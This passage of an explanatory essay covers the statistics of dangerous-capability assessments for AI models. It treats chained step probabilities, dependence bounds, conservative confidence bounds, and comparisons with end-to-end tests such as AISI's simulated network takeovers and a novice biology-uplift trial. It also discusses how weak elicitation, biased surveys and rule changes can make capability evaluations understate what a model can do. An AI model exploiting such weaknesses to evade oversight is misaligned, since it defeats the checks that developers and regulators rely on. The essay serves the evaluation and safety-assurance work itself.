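When the limit is 2.5 times the product of the rates, raising every rate in a four-step chain by 26% reverses the verdict, since 2.5^(1/4) is about 1.26. In a 20-step chain with the same gap between product and limit, raising each rate by 5% would be enough.

An error in a single step would have to be much larger to reverse the verdict. Step 4 would have to rise by a factor of 2.5, from 0.25 to 0.625, and step 1 or step 2 would have to rise from 0.4 to 1. An error in step 3 alone could not reverse the verdict, because even certain success there raises the product only to 0.04. An independent route that nobody listed would reverse it with only about a 3% chance of success.

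Whether such errors are plausible depends on how the testers got the rates. Suppose they made 20 attempts at each step and saw 8, 8, 10 and 5 successes. The exact 95% interval for step 4 runs from 9% to 49%, so chance alone is unlikely to hide a true rate of 62.5%. Raising every rate by 26% would keep each well inside its own interval. Weak elicitation can easily lower all four rates together, which chance seldom does. It can also hide a 2.5-fold difference at a single step, as was shown when GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher with better software.

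Numerical analysts, who study errors in computer calculations, use a similar measure called backward error. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) defines it as the smallest change to the data that would make the computed answer exactly right, whereas forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one. James Wilkinson developed this kind of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. If the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty already in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect.

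An assessor does much the same by finding the smallest change in the success rates that would make the opposite verdict correct, then comparing it with the uncertainty in those rates. A small figure reassures the numerical analyst, but it should worry the assessor because an ordinary testing error could reverse the verdict.

Higham also gives a rule of thumb:

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

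The condition number measures how strongly the answer responds to changes in the data. If every rate in a chain of n steps changes by the same small proportion, the condition number is n, so an error of 1% in each of four steps changes the product by about 4%. This approximation works only for small errors. If each of the four rates is 26% too high, it predicts that the product will be 104% too high, but the actual error is about 150%.

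### Which doubt to investigate first

In the seven-part fragment, resolving the doubt about detection raised confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about shutdown raised it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely each doubt is to prove justified and how much work it would take to find out. They would start with doubts about the logic of the argument, then take those that could force wide changes to the system or the safety case, since such changes can make other work useless. They rank the rest by a score:

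priority = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is not) ÷ effort

Each input is a number from 0 to 1. A team can weight the inputs differently if it sets the weights in advance. With equal weights and hypothetical inputs, the score for the doubt about detection is (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.38, and the score for the doubt about shutdown is (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85.

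The gain in confidence hardly affects these scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. Barrett and colleagues notice this and recommend trying different weights. A bigger problem is that the formula adds the gain to the probability, so a doubt with no effect on the conclusion could rank first if it is easy to check and probably justified. This is partly defensible because, in their method, an unresolved doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported. The team therefore has to deal with every doubt, and finding a fatal one early saves work.

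A developer that has to decide soon should first investigate the doubts that could change its decision. If it requires 95% confidence, it needs a better argument, because resolving both doubts raises confidence only to 28%. In the four-step chain, more runs of step 3 can't reverse the verdict by themselves, but trying better software on all four steps might.

### What an unexpected success says about the steps

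Sometimes testers have evidence about the chain as a whole. Suppose they run the task end to end 20 times, and its estimated success rate is 0.02. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 33%, so a single success doesn't contradict the estimate. The chance of three or more successes is only 0.7%, so if that happens, the assessor should look for a fault in the chain.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible fault given the outcome is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that it would produce that outcome. Suppose the assessor had put the probability of weak elicitation at 0.20 and that of an overlooked route at 0.05, and that either would have made the successes equally likely. If exactly one of them occurred, weak elicitation is four times as likely as an overlooked route, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%.

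The four-to-one ratio assumes that the two faults can't occur together. If they are independent, the chance of weak elicitation alone is 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.19, and the chance of an overlooked route alone is 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04. Given that exactly one occurred, the ratio is then 4.75 to 1. The ratio also depends on how well each fault explains the outcome. Starting from four to one, the two explanations would be equally probable if an overlooked route were four times as likely as weak elicitation to produce three successes. If the assessor had set aside another 0.05 for a fault that nobody had thought of, the probability of weak elicitation would fall from 80% to 67%.

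Each explanation calls for a different correction. If elicitation was weak, the assessor should raise the rates for all the steps and distrust any other test that used the same setup. If the model found a new route, the assessor can keep the measured rates but has to add that route to the calculation. Reading the successful runs will often show which explanation is correct.

### When the expected verdict shapes the evidence

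An unexpected success is new evidence, and an assessor shouldn't dismiss it because they already expected a different verdict. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is 80% likely to lack a capability, which is odds of four to one. A test result that is twice as likely from a capable model should reduce those odds to two to one, or 67%. If the assessor calls the result a fluke because they are already sure the model lacks the capability, their estimate stays at 80%.

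Barrett and colleagues have a checklist for finding such errors in a safety case. It includes circularity, as when a developer cites a test as evidence that a system lacks an ability, although the test's designers assumed that AI systems lacked it. It also includes confirmation bias, which could lead a developer to choose tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous skill, and anchoring, in which an early estimate influences later ones too much. None of these errors requires dishonesty. People building a safety case are trying to reach a particular conclusion, and psychologists have found that this can distort how people search for and interpret evidence.

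Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how an expected verdict might influence the evidence. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most automated tests, and on one it made a program run 427 times faster, above Anthropic's mark of 300. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to the system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, 11 thought it unlikely that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

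METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the most important question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic strongly pressured the five staff members, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16.

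Following up on only the higher-risk answers biases the result even if every conversation is fair. Suppose one answer in ten rests on a misunderstanding, whichever way the person answered. Checking the five higher-risk answers would correct about half a mistake on average and leave about one among the other 11. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by contacting all 16 people, or a random sample of them.

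The survey defined its lowest available answer, "unlikely", as a chance below 50%, so every respondent could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Mowshowitz objects that even a 10% chance would be too high for a developer to say it had ruled out the threshold, and asks how many people would have had to say yes to change the verdict. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage.

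METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from the model was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. The later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't make the survey stronger evidence for it.

A developer can also protect an expected verdict by changing the rules. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In a statement quoted in the forum discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity and said the new tests gave a stronger assessment. The policy has changed again since the survey. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 version the most significant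 update yet. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition of the threshold for AI research and said the substance had not significantly changed.

None of this shows that Anthropic changed a rule to get the verdict it wanted. Tests become too easy and definitions turn out to be vague, so a policy that nobody could amend would soon be useless. Barnett and Thiergart propose predefined "red lines", at which development must stop, and "yellow lines", at which it may proceed only with extreme caution. A developer that wants to move such a line could publish the current model's verdict under both the old rule and the new one. Readers could then see whether the change decided the outcome and, if it did, which part of the justification to examine.

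Fixing the rules doesn't help if the premises behind them are wrong, and a developer may have stopped questioning its own. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that reviewers list the risks themselves, and decide which parts of the argument are weakest, before reading the developer's view. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of a top human to do so. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

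The first example is a serious problem for the premise. The second falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe, which can create its own bias. Barrett and colleagues compare this arrangement to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence each argue one side and their biases largely cancel out. But a trial also has a judge, whereas in most of these assessments the developer makes the final decision.

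## How can the error be bounded when the steps may depend on each other?

A developer's bias, a poorly equipped model or a faulty grader can distort every judgement in an assessment at once. When steps or premises share a common cause like these, multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong answer even if every probability is right.

Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to be strong or weak at some kind of work. (The figures here and below are invented unless a source is named.) A strong model passes each of five steps 90% of the time, and a weak one passes each 30% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 0.6, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.08. But a strong model has a 0.59 chance (0.9⁵) of completing the chain, and a weak one has a 0.002 chance (0.3⁵). These average 0.30, nearly four times the product.

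As in the earlier example of easy and hard targets, the product is too low because each success makes it more likely that the model is strong and will pass the next step.

### Errors that move together

Testing errors behave in a similar way. If each of five measured rates is typically 10% off and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is 10% × √5, or about 22%. If all five errors move together, they add up to about 50%. (That sum is an approximation. Five rates that are all 10% too high make the product 61% too high, and five that are all 10% too low make it 41% too low.)

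Partial dependence also matters, especially in long chains. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error for n steps is about 10% × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.2 raises this error from 22% to 30% for five steps, but from 45% to 98% for 20 steps.

Judgements can share causes too. A grader that misses a certain kind of success affects every test that relies on it, much as weak elicitation does. Experts who agree may have read the same reports. They may also have used the same early version of a model, as most of the experts who worked with Claude Mythos 5.1 did.

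Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often AI agents fail together. They gave 18,000 missions to pairs of agents working in sequence and scored the results without an AI judge. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Each agent failed about 39% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, the 90.0% would have been only about 24%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

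The missions were not grading tasks, so the 90% may not apply to AI graders. If it did, two copies of a grader that misses 10% of real successes would miss about 9.5% of them in common, compared with 1% for two independent graders with the same miss rate.

Whether the error is dangerous depends on what the assessor multiplies. This table assumes that the common cause makes the items succeed or fail together:

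| What the assessor multiplies | Result of ignoring the common cause | Effect on a "not reached" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of steps that must all succeed | The task looks harder than it is | Too easy to reach |
| Probabilities of premises that must all be true | The argument looks weaker than it is | Too hard to reach |
| Doubts in separate lines of evidence for one claim | The claim looks better supported than it is | Too easy to reach |

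Bhardwaj and colleagues want the chain of steps to work, so they regard the product as a cautious estimate. In a dangerous-capability assessment, the same underestimate of the chain's chance of success is unsafe.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even if an assessor knows nothing about how the steps depend on each other, their separate success rates limit the chance of completing all of them. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

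max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because a model cannot complete the chain more often than it passes the hardest step. The lower bound uses the same reasoning as the sum-of-doubts rule. For example, a model that passes five steps at rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, each measured over the same 100 targets, fails on 20, 30, 50, 40 and 10 of them. Those 150 failures could be spread out so that every target has at least one, or overlap so that only 50 targets do. The chance of completing all five steps is therefore between 0 and 0.5, and the product of the rates, 0.15, is only one of the possible values.

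The lower bound is often useless. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that it is zero whenever the average rate is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five steps. But a developer that wants to conclude "not reached" needs only the upper bound. The five rates are enough to conclude this for a threshold of 0.6, but for a threshold of 0.3 the developer would need to know more about how the steps depend on each other.

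Testers can learn more by counting how often two steps succeed on the same target. If steps 3 and 4 both succeed on only 35% of targets, the model cannot complete the whole chain on more than 35%. Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this idea by using a computer to find the most extreme result among all patterns of dependence that fit the counts. On data from a four-stage task, adding counts for groups of three stages narrowed the range of possible results by 86%.

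They also show why it is risky to assume a standard formula for the dependence instead. Suppose three steps each succeed 60% of the time, and any two of them succeed together 46.5% of the time. The chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 33% to 46.5%, but one common formula gives a single value of 39%. More data on single steps and pairs would narrow the interval around 39% without showing whether 39% is right.

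If several routes lead to the harm, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the best route and no higher than the sum of all their chances. Suppose the hardest step has a success rate of 0.02 on one route and 0.03 on the other. Each route can succeed no more often than its hardest step, so an attacker who can try both has at most a 0.05 chance of success, however the steps or routes depend on each other.

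### Resting the claim on one step

Because of the upper bound, an inability claim can rest on a single well-tested step. If a model fails step 3 in all 150 independent runs, its success rate there is below 2% with 95% confidence, and so is its chance of completing the chain. The developer doesn't need to test the other steps or know how they depend on step 3. Five steps with success rates of 46% each would also give a chance of about 2% if they were independent, but if they share a common cause, the chance could be as high as 46%.

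The Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessment uses this reasoning. It needs a realistic test, strong elicitation, and a step that the attacker cannot bypass or get done elsewhere. Suppose step 3 has a rate of 0.02 and the other four steps have rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. If the attacker can hire a specialist for step 3, the upper bound rises from 0.02 to 0.6.

Testers should choose the step before they see the results. If they test five steps and then pick the one with the lowest score, that score may be low partly by chance. Alternatively, they can calculate a 99% limit for each of the five steps. All five limits then hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, so they can use the lowest.

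Repeated attempts weaken the claim. With a 2% limit on each attempt, the chance of passing step 3 at least once in 20 attempts could be as high as 40%. This limit holds however the attempts depend on each other, as long as the chance on each one stays below 2%. An attacker who learns from failures could raise that chance and exceed the 40% limit. To keep the chance over 20 attempts below 10%, testers would have to show a success rate below 0.5% per attempt, which takes about 600 runs without a success.

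A second blocked step gives some protection. If the model never passes step 1 either, an attacker who finds a way around step 3 is still blocked at step 1. But weak elicitation could have caused the failures at both steps.

### Intervals and probability boxes

Testers seldom know a success rate exactly, but they can carry an interval for each rate through the calculation. Suppose each of the five rates above could be 0.1 higher or lower. If the steps are independent, multiplying the lower ends and then the upper ends puts the chance that all five steps succeed between 0.07 and 0.30. If the dependence is unknown, the range is 0 to 0.6. If each rate has a separate 95% interval, the confidence that all five intervals contain the true rates is only guaranteed to be at least 75%, and the same guarantee applies to the ranges calculated from them.

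A probability box is a compromise between an interval, which doesn't show which of its values are more likely, and a full probability distribution, which often requires more detail than an expert can give. For each of several values, the expert gives a lowest and a highest probability that the rate is below it.

For example, an expert might give a 60% to 80% chance that a model's success rate is below 0.05, and at least a 90% chance that it is below 0.2. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. To find the highest average that fits, the assessor puts 60% of the probability at 0.05, 30% at 0.2 and 10% at 1:

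0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.19

The average is lowest when 80% of the probability is at 0 and 20% is at 0.05, which gives 0.01. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore between 1% and 19%. More than half of the 19% comes from the 10% of probability that the expert left unassigned above 0.2.

A probability box could also show how much the results of Murray and colleagues depend on the distributions they chose for their simulation.

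### A bound that includes doubt about the argument

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who can give only one point of such a box. They were interested in how often safety software fails when needed. In a capability assessment, the corresponding event is a model completing a harmful task in one attempt.

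The expert believes that the rate of the event is at most y, with doubt x. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of the event is therefore at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 5% doubt that the rate is below 0.001, the bound on the chance of success is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the argument. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is ten times lower would reduce the bound only to 5.0%, while halving the doubt would reduce it to 2.6%. A developer that reports a success rate "below 0.1%, with 95% confidence" has therefore shown only that the chance of success is at most about 5.1%.

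The doubt does not grow with each attempt, because the argument is either right or wrong for all of them. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most

x + (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − y)¹⁰⁰)

which is 14% in this example. An assessor who treated 5.1% as an independent chance on every attempt would get 99.5%. Bishop and colleagues warn against that shortcut.

They consider the bound too pessimistic to be useful when it rests only on prior belief, but it falls quickly as tests pass without the event. These are their results for an expert who starts with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%:

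| Tests without the event | Highest chance of the event on the next attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% |
| 1 | 1.33% |
| 10 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

A single test without the event rules out a rate of 1, and further tests make other high rates implausible. The bound never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has said nothing about lower rates. If the expert also gives a 50% chance that the event is impossible (for an AI model, that it cannot do the task at all), 1,000 tests bring the bound down to about 0.02%.

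These results assume that the scoring is perfect and that the tests represent real use, but assessors often doubt those assumptions. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of doubt come from the possibility that attackers have a much better way to elicit the capability. Fifty failed runs with the testers' own setup provide no evidence about that possibility, so the bound remains just above 2%.

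This approach also assumes that the tests are independent, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends it to assessors who doubt that. In the worst case, the dependence makes a clean record likely even though the true rate is above the claimed limit. If one fault in the setup decides the result of all 50 runs, they provide no more evidence than one run, which leaves the bound at 1.33%.

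### Safety margins

A developer can allow for error by requiring a model's score to be well below the threshold. This margin covers numerical errors up to its own size, so it must be larger if several steps can be wrong in the same direction at once. If the true rate at only one step could be 1.5 times the measured rate, a 1.5-fold margin is enough. If the true rates at all five steps could be that much higher, their product could be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the measured product. Even a tenfold margin would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with better software.

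A safety margin can also fail to make up for doubt about an estimate. Bishop and colleagues describe an informal argument used in safety work that if an expert is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, it is safe to treat that probability as certainly below 1 in 1,000. Their formula instead gives a bound of about 1 in 100, which is ten times higher, because of the expert's 1% doubt.

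Sometimes the better solution is to rely less on the uncertain claim. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

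An AI developer can similarly rely less on a "not reached" verdict by adding safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

### Separate lines of evidence

A second line of evidence can reduce doubt about a claim, but the reduction depends on what the two lines share. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system supported by two arguments. One relied on tests, which a faulty scorer could undermine. The other relied on checking the software against its specification, which could itself be wrong. In one example, each argument alone left a doubt of 0.12 and the two together left 0.045, whereas multiplying the doubts as if the arguments were independent would have given 0.014.

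In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the scorer was always right when the specification was wrong, the remaining doubt was 0.00022. If the scorer was always wrong in those cases, the doubt was 0.098, about 450 times as high. An assessor therefore needs to know how likely the two faults are to occur together, as well as how likely each one is.

Unless we know how far two lines of evidence address the same concerns, adding the second may not guarantee any improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two lines that each provide 49% confidence. Together, the lines could provide anything from 49%, if they address the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones.

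Favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In an example that Littlewood and Wright found by searching for surprising cases, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in a system from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so long a run without failures suggested that the scorer was missing them. They take no position on whether real experts would hold the beliefs that produce this result. But capability testers should similarly suspect a broken setup if a model fails every task, including ones that weaker models pass.

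In an inability argument, an automated test and a trial with human users could provide fairly independent evidence. They use different tasks and scoring, so one faulty grader would not affect both. They would still share a weakness if both used a version of the model that often refused to help. Barrett and colleagues think high overall confidence might be easier to reach with several different arguments for the same claim than with a single argument in which every premise must be true.

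A record of dependencies would help reviewers judge how independent the pieces of evidence are. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching such a record to every piece of evidence about an AI system, mainly so that a change to one component invalidates only the results that rely on it. The record could also show which results share a grader, a prompt or a model version. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

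### Outside review

Britain's nuclear safety principles, which Bishop and colleagues quote, require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, preferably by different methods. The principles also require an independent assessment of the tests. For AI, Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's argument.

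Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and reviewers would find 60% of such flaws. If they find none, and never raise a false alarm, the remaining doubt is

0.10 × 0.40 ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

But suppose the reviewers would always miss half of the possible flaws because they share the developer's assumptions, and would find 60% of the others. The doubt then falls only to about 7.2%. Reviewers with different training, their own tests and full access to the model should share fewer blind spots with the developer. Nobody can measure the remaining overlap directly, so any estimate of the reduction is itself a judgement.

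### Routes that nobody has listed

All of these calculations start from a list of steps and routes. The smallest success rate limits the chance of completing a listed route, but it doesn't limit the chance of an attack that avoids all the listed steps. The formula of Bishop and colleagues includes a missing route only as part of the doubt x. Someone has to estimate that part, and more runs of the listed steps will not reduce it.

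Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a separate condition and multiply the confidence from the evidence by the confidence that this condition holds. In one example, two independent lines of evidence provide 95% and 90% confidence, which combine to 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that the two lines are adequately diverse and independent, the total falls to 89.5%. An assessor could treat a list of routes in the same way. If the assessor is 90% confident that the list is complete, perfect evidence about every route on it still guarantees only 90% confidence in the inability claim. To raise that figure, someone has to look for routes not on the list.

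## Do judgements built up from steps agree with tests of the whole?

An end-to-end test needs no list of steps and no assumption about how they depend on each other, so it can find a route that nobody listed. Evaluators who have also judged the task step by step can compare the two results. Højmark and colleagues did this on ten small tasks, and the product of the step probabilities was too low on all ten when only the final answer counted. For larger tasks, the evidence comes from simulated cyberattacks, a laboratory trial and METR's time horizons. This evidence is less direct because none of the testers measured every step separately.

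### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated attack on a company's network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

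If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate at each would be

rate per step = (rate for the whole attack)^(1/32)

This gives per-step rates of 96.3% for the April version of Mythos Preview and 98.4% for the May version. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the rate for the whole attack. An assessor with only step-level tests would have to measure each rate very precisely to predict either result.

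The published averages give some reason to doubt that the steps are equally hard. If a run ends at the first step the model fails, a 96.3% success rate on every step would give an average of about 18 completed steps, but AISI observed 22. The seven unfinished runs averaged nearly 18 steps, whereas equally hard steps would give about 12. For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance of finishing, yet none of its ten runs finished. Both models' results would make sense if the hardest steps came late in the attack, so that many runs stopped only after getting well into it. With so few runs, both could also be due to chance. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

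A second simulation provides stronger evidence. The May version of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having only seven steps. At 98.4% per step, the model should have finished it 89% of the time. Three successes in ten is far too few for that, so steps in the two simulations can't be equivalent. The number of steps depends partly on how finely the designers divided the work.

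Scores on separate tasks can be even more misleading. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which test individual hacking skills. An assessor who used 73% as the success rate for each of the 32 steps would have predicted one success in about 24,000 attempts. The model actually finished three times in ten, presumably because many of the steps are much easier than an expert-level challenge.

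### What ten attempts can show

The exact binomial intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely:

| Version | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the whole attack | Equivalent rate per step, if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 91.9% to 98.7% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95.9% to 99.6% |

These results alone are weak evidence that the versions differ in capability, though the overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equally capable. If they were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of the successes about 18% of the time. Testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI has better evidence that the newer version is stronger, because it finished Cooling Tower, which the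 April version could not.

Step-level records helped explain that earlier failure. AISI noted that the April version got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the comparison is between people's results on separate tasks and the number who completed a sequence of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally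 block dangerous requests.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence, tasks 2 to 4. To decide how many people they needed, the researchers had estimated the success rate at each of these tasks from pilot work and combined the estimates. Separately, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted the results. The table shows how these expectations compare with the outcome:

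| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task 2, assumed | 53% | 58% |
| Task 3, assumed | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Task 4, assumed | 42% | 63% |
| All three, built up from the tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three, forecast by the survey | 12% | 27% |
| All three, observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The estimate built up from the tasks was nearly three times too high for the internet group and nearly eight times too high for the AI group. The survey forecasts were also too high, but closer. The researchers assumed that success at task 2 and success at task 4 were correlated, which made some difference to the estimate. Multiplying the three rates as if they were independent would have given 13% and 31%, still well above the results.

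Most of the error came from tasks 3 and 4. Participants did at least as well on task 2 as the researchers had assumed, with 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeding. But of the 42 people in the internet group who passed task 2, only five (12%) also completed tasks 3 and 4, compared with the 35% implied by the assumptions. In the AI group, four of 53 (8%) did, compared with an implied 70%. Even a sound method of combining steps could not have corrected estimates this far off.

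These counts also show why a gain at one step may not lead to a gain overall. People with AI were 1.25 times as likely as those without it to pass task 2, but among those who passed, people with AI were only 0.63 times as likely to complete the rest. Multiplying 1.25 by 0.63 gives the overall ratio of 0.79. AI may have helped weaker participants pass task 2, only for them to fail later. Chance could equally explain the result, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, and the 95% interval for the overall ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

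### Compounding the uplift

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They did this after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. In the model, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half.

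An assessor might be tempted to multiply this ratio over the three core tasks:

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical task | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| Three tasks, errors moving together | 0.41 | 2.9 | 18 |
| Three tasks, independent errors | 0.9 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Core sequence, estimated directly from the same model | 0.69 | 1.32 | 2.35 |

If the true ratio is the same at every task, cubing it widens the interval, so that its ends differ by a factor of 44 instead of 3.5. Independent errors partly cancel, but the ends still differ by a factor of about nine. The direct estimate for the sequence is much lower and more precise than either of these estimates.

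The main reason is that uplift at a typical task is an average over everyone who attempts it, whereas uplift over the sequence depends on how much AI helps at each task among people who have passed the earlier ones. Those people tend to be more able and would often succeed without AI. The statistical model allows for differences in skill between participants, and it estimates results for these three tasks in particular, including task 3, where the AI group did no better. An assessor who cubed 1.42 would be assuming that AI helps equally at every task and that a new group of people attempts each one.

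The step records favour AI more than the final results do. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was the last step of task 3, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers and participants struggled to get correct ones. Getting further is still useful evidence of uplift, because someone with more time or a better model might finish. But if everyone stops at the same obstacle, progress on the earlier steps doesn't raise the number who complete the work.

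The trial cannot rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a baseline of 6.6%, doubling the odds would bring the rate to about 12%. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The models that Anthropic placed at CB-1 and near the border of CB-2 in 2026 came out later. The finding gives assessors of those models a reason not to infer laboratory success from high benchmark scores, but it is only weak evidence that a newer model lacks the capability.

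For earlier models, results on computer-based tests already differed widely from results in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI had about four times the odds of answering correctly on computer-based biology tests, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a long-form virology test, where the two groups scored about the same. An assessor who assumed the same average gain on each laboratory task would have expected a large effect in the trial.

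### A constant chance of failure

METR's time horizons provide a third comparison, between an AI model's performance on short tasks and on long ones. If a long task is a chain of short ones, success on the short ones should predict success on the long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made this into a simple mathematical model. He supposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, where a minute means the time a human would take. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

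P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, or "half-life". Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord thought that a constant failure rate would be indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps, all of them necessary, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

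The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% of the time:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

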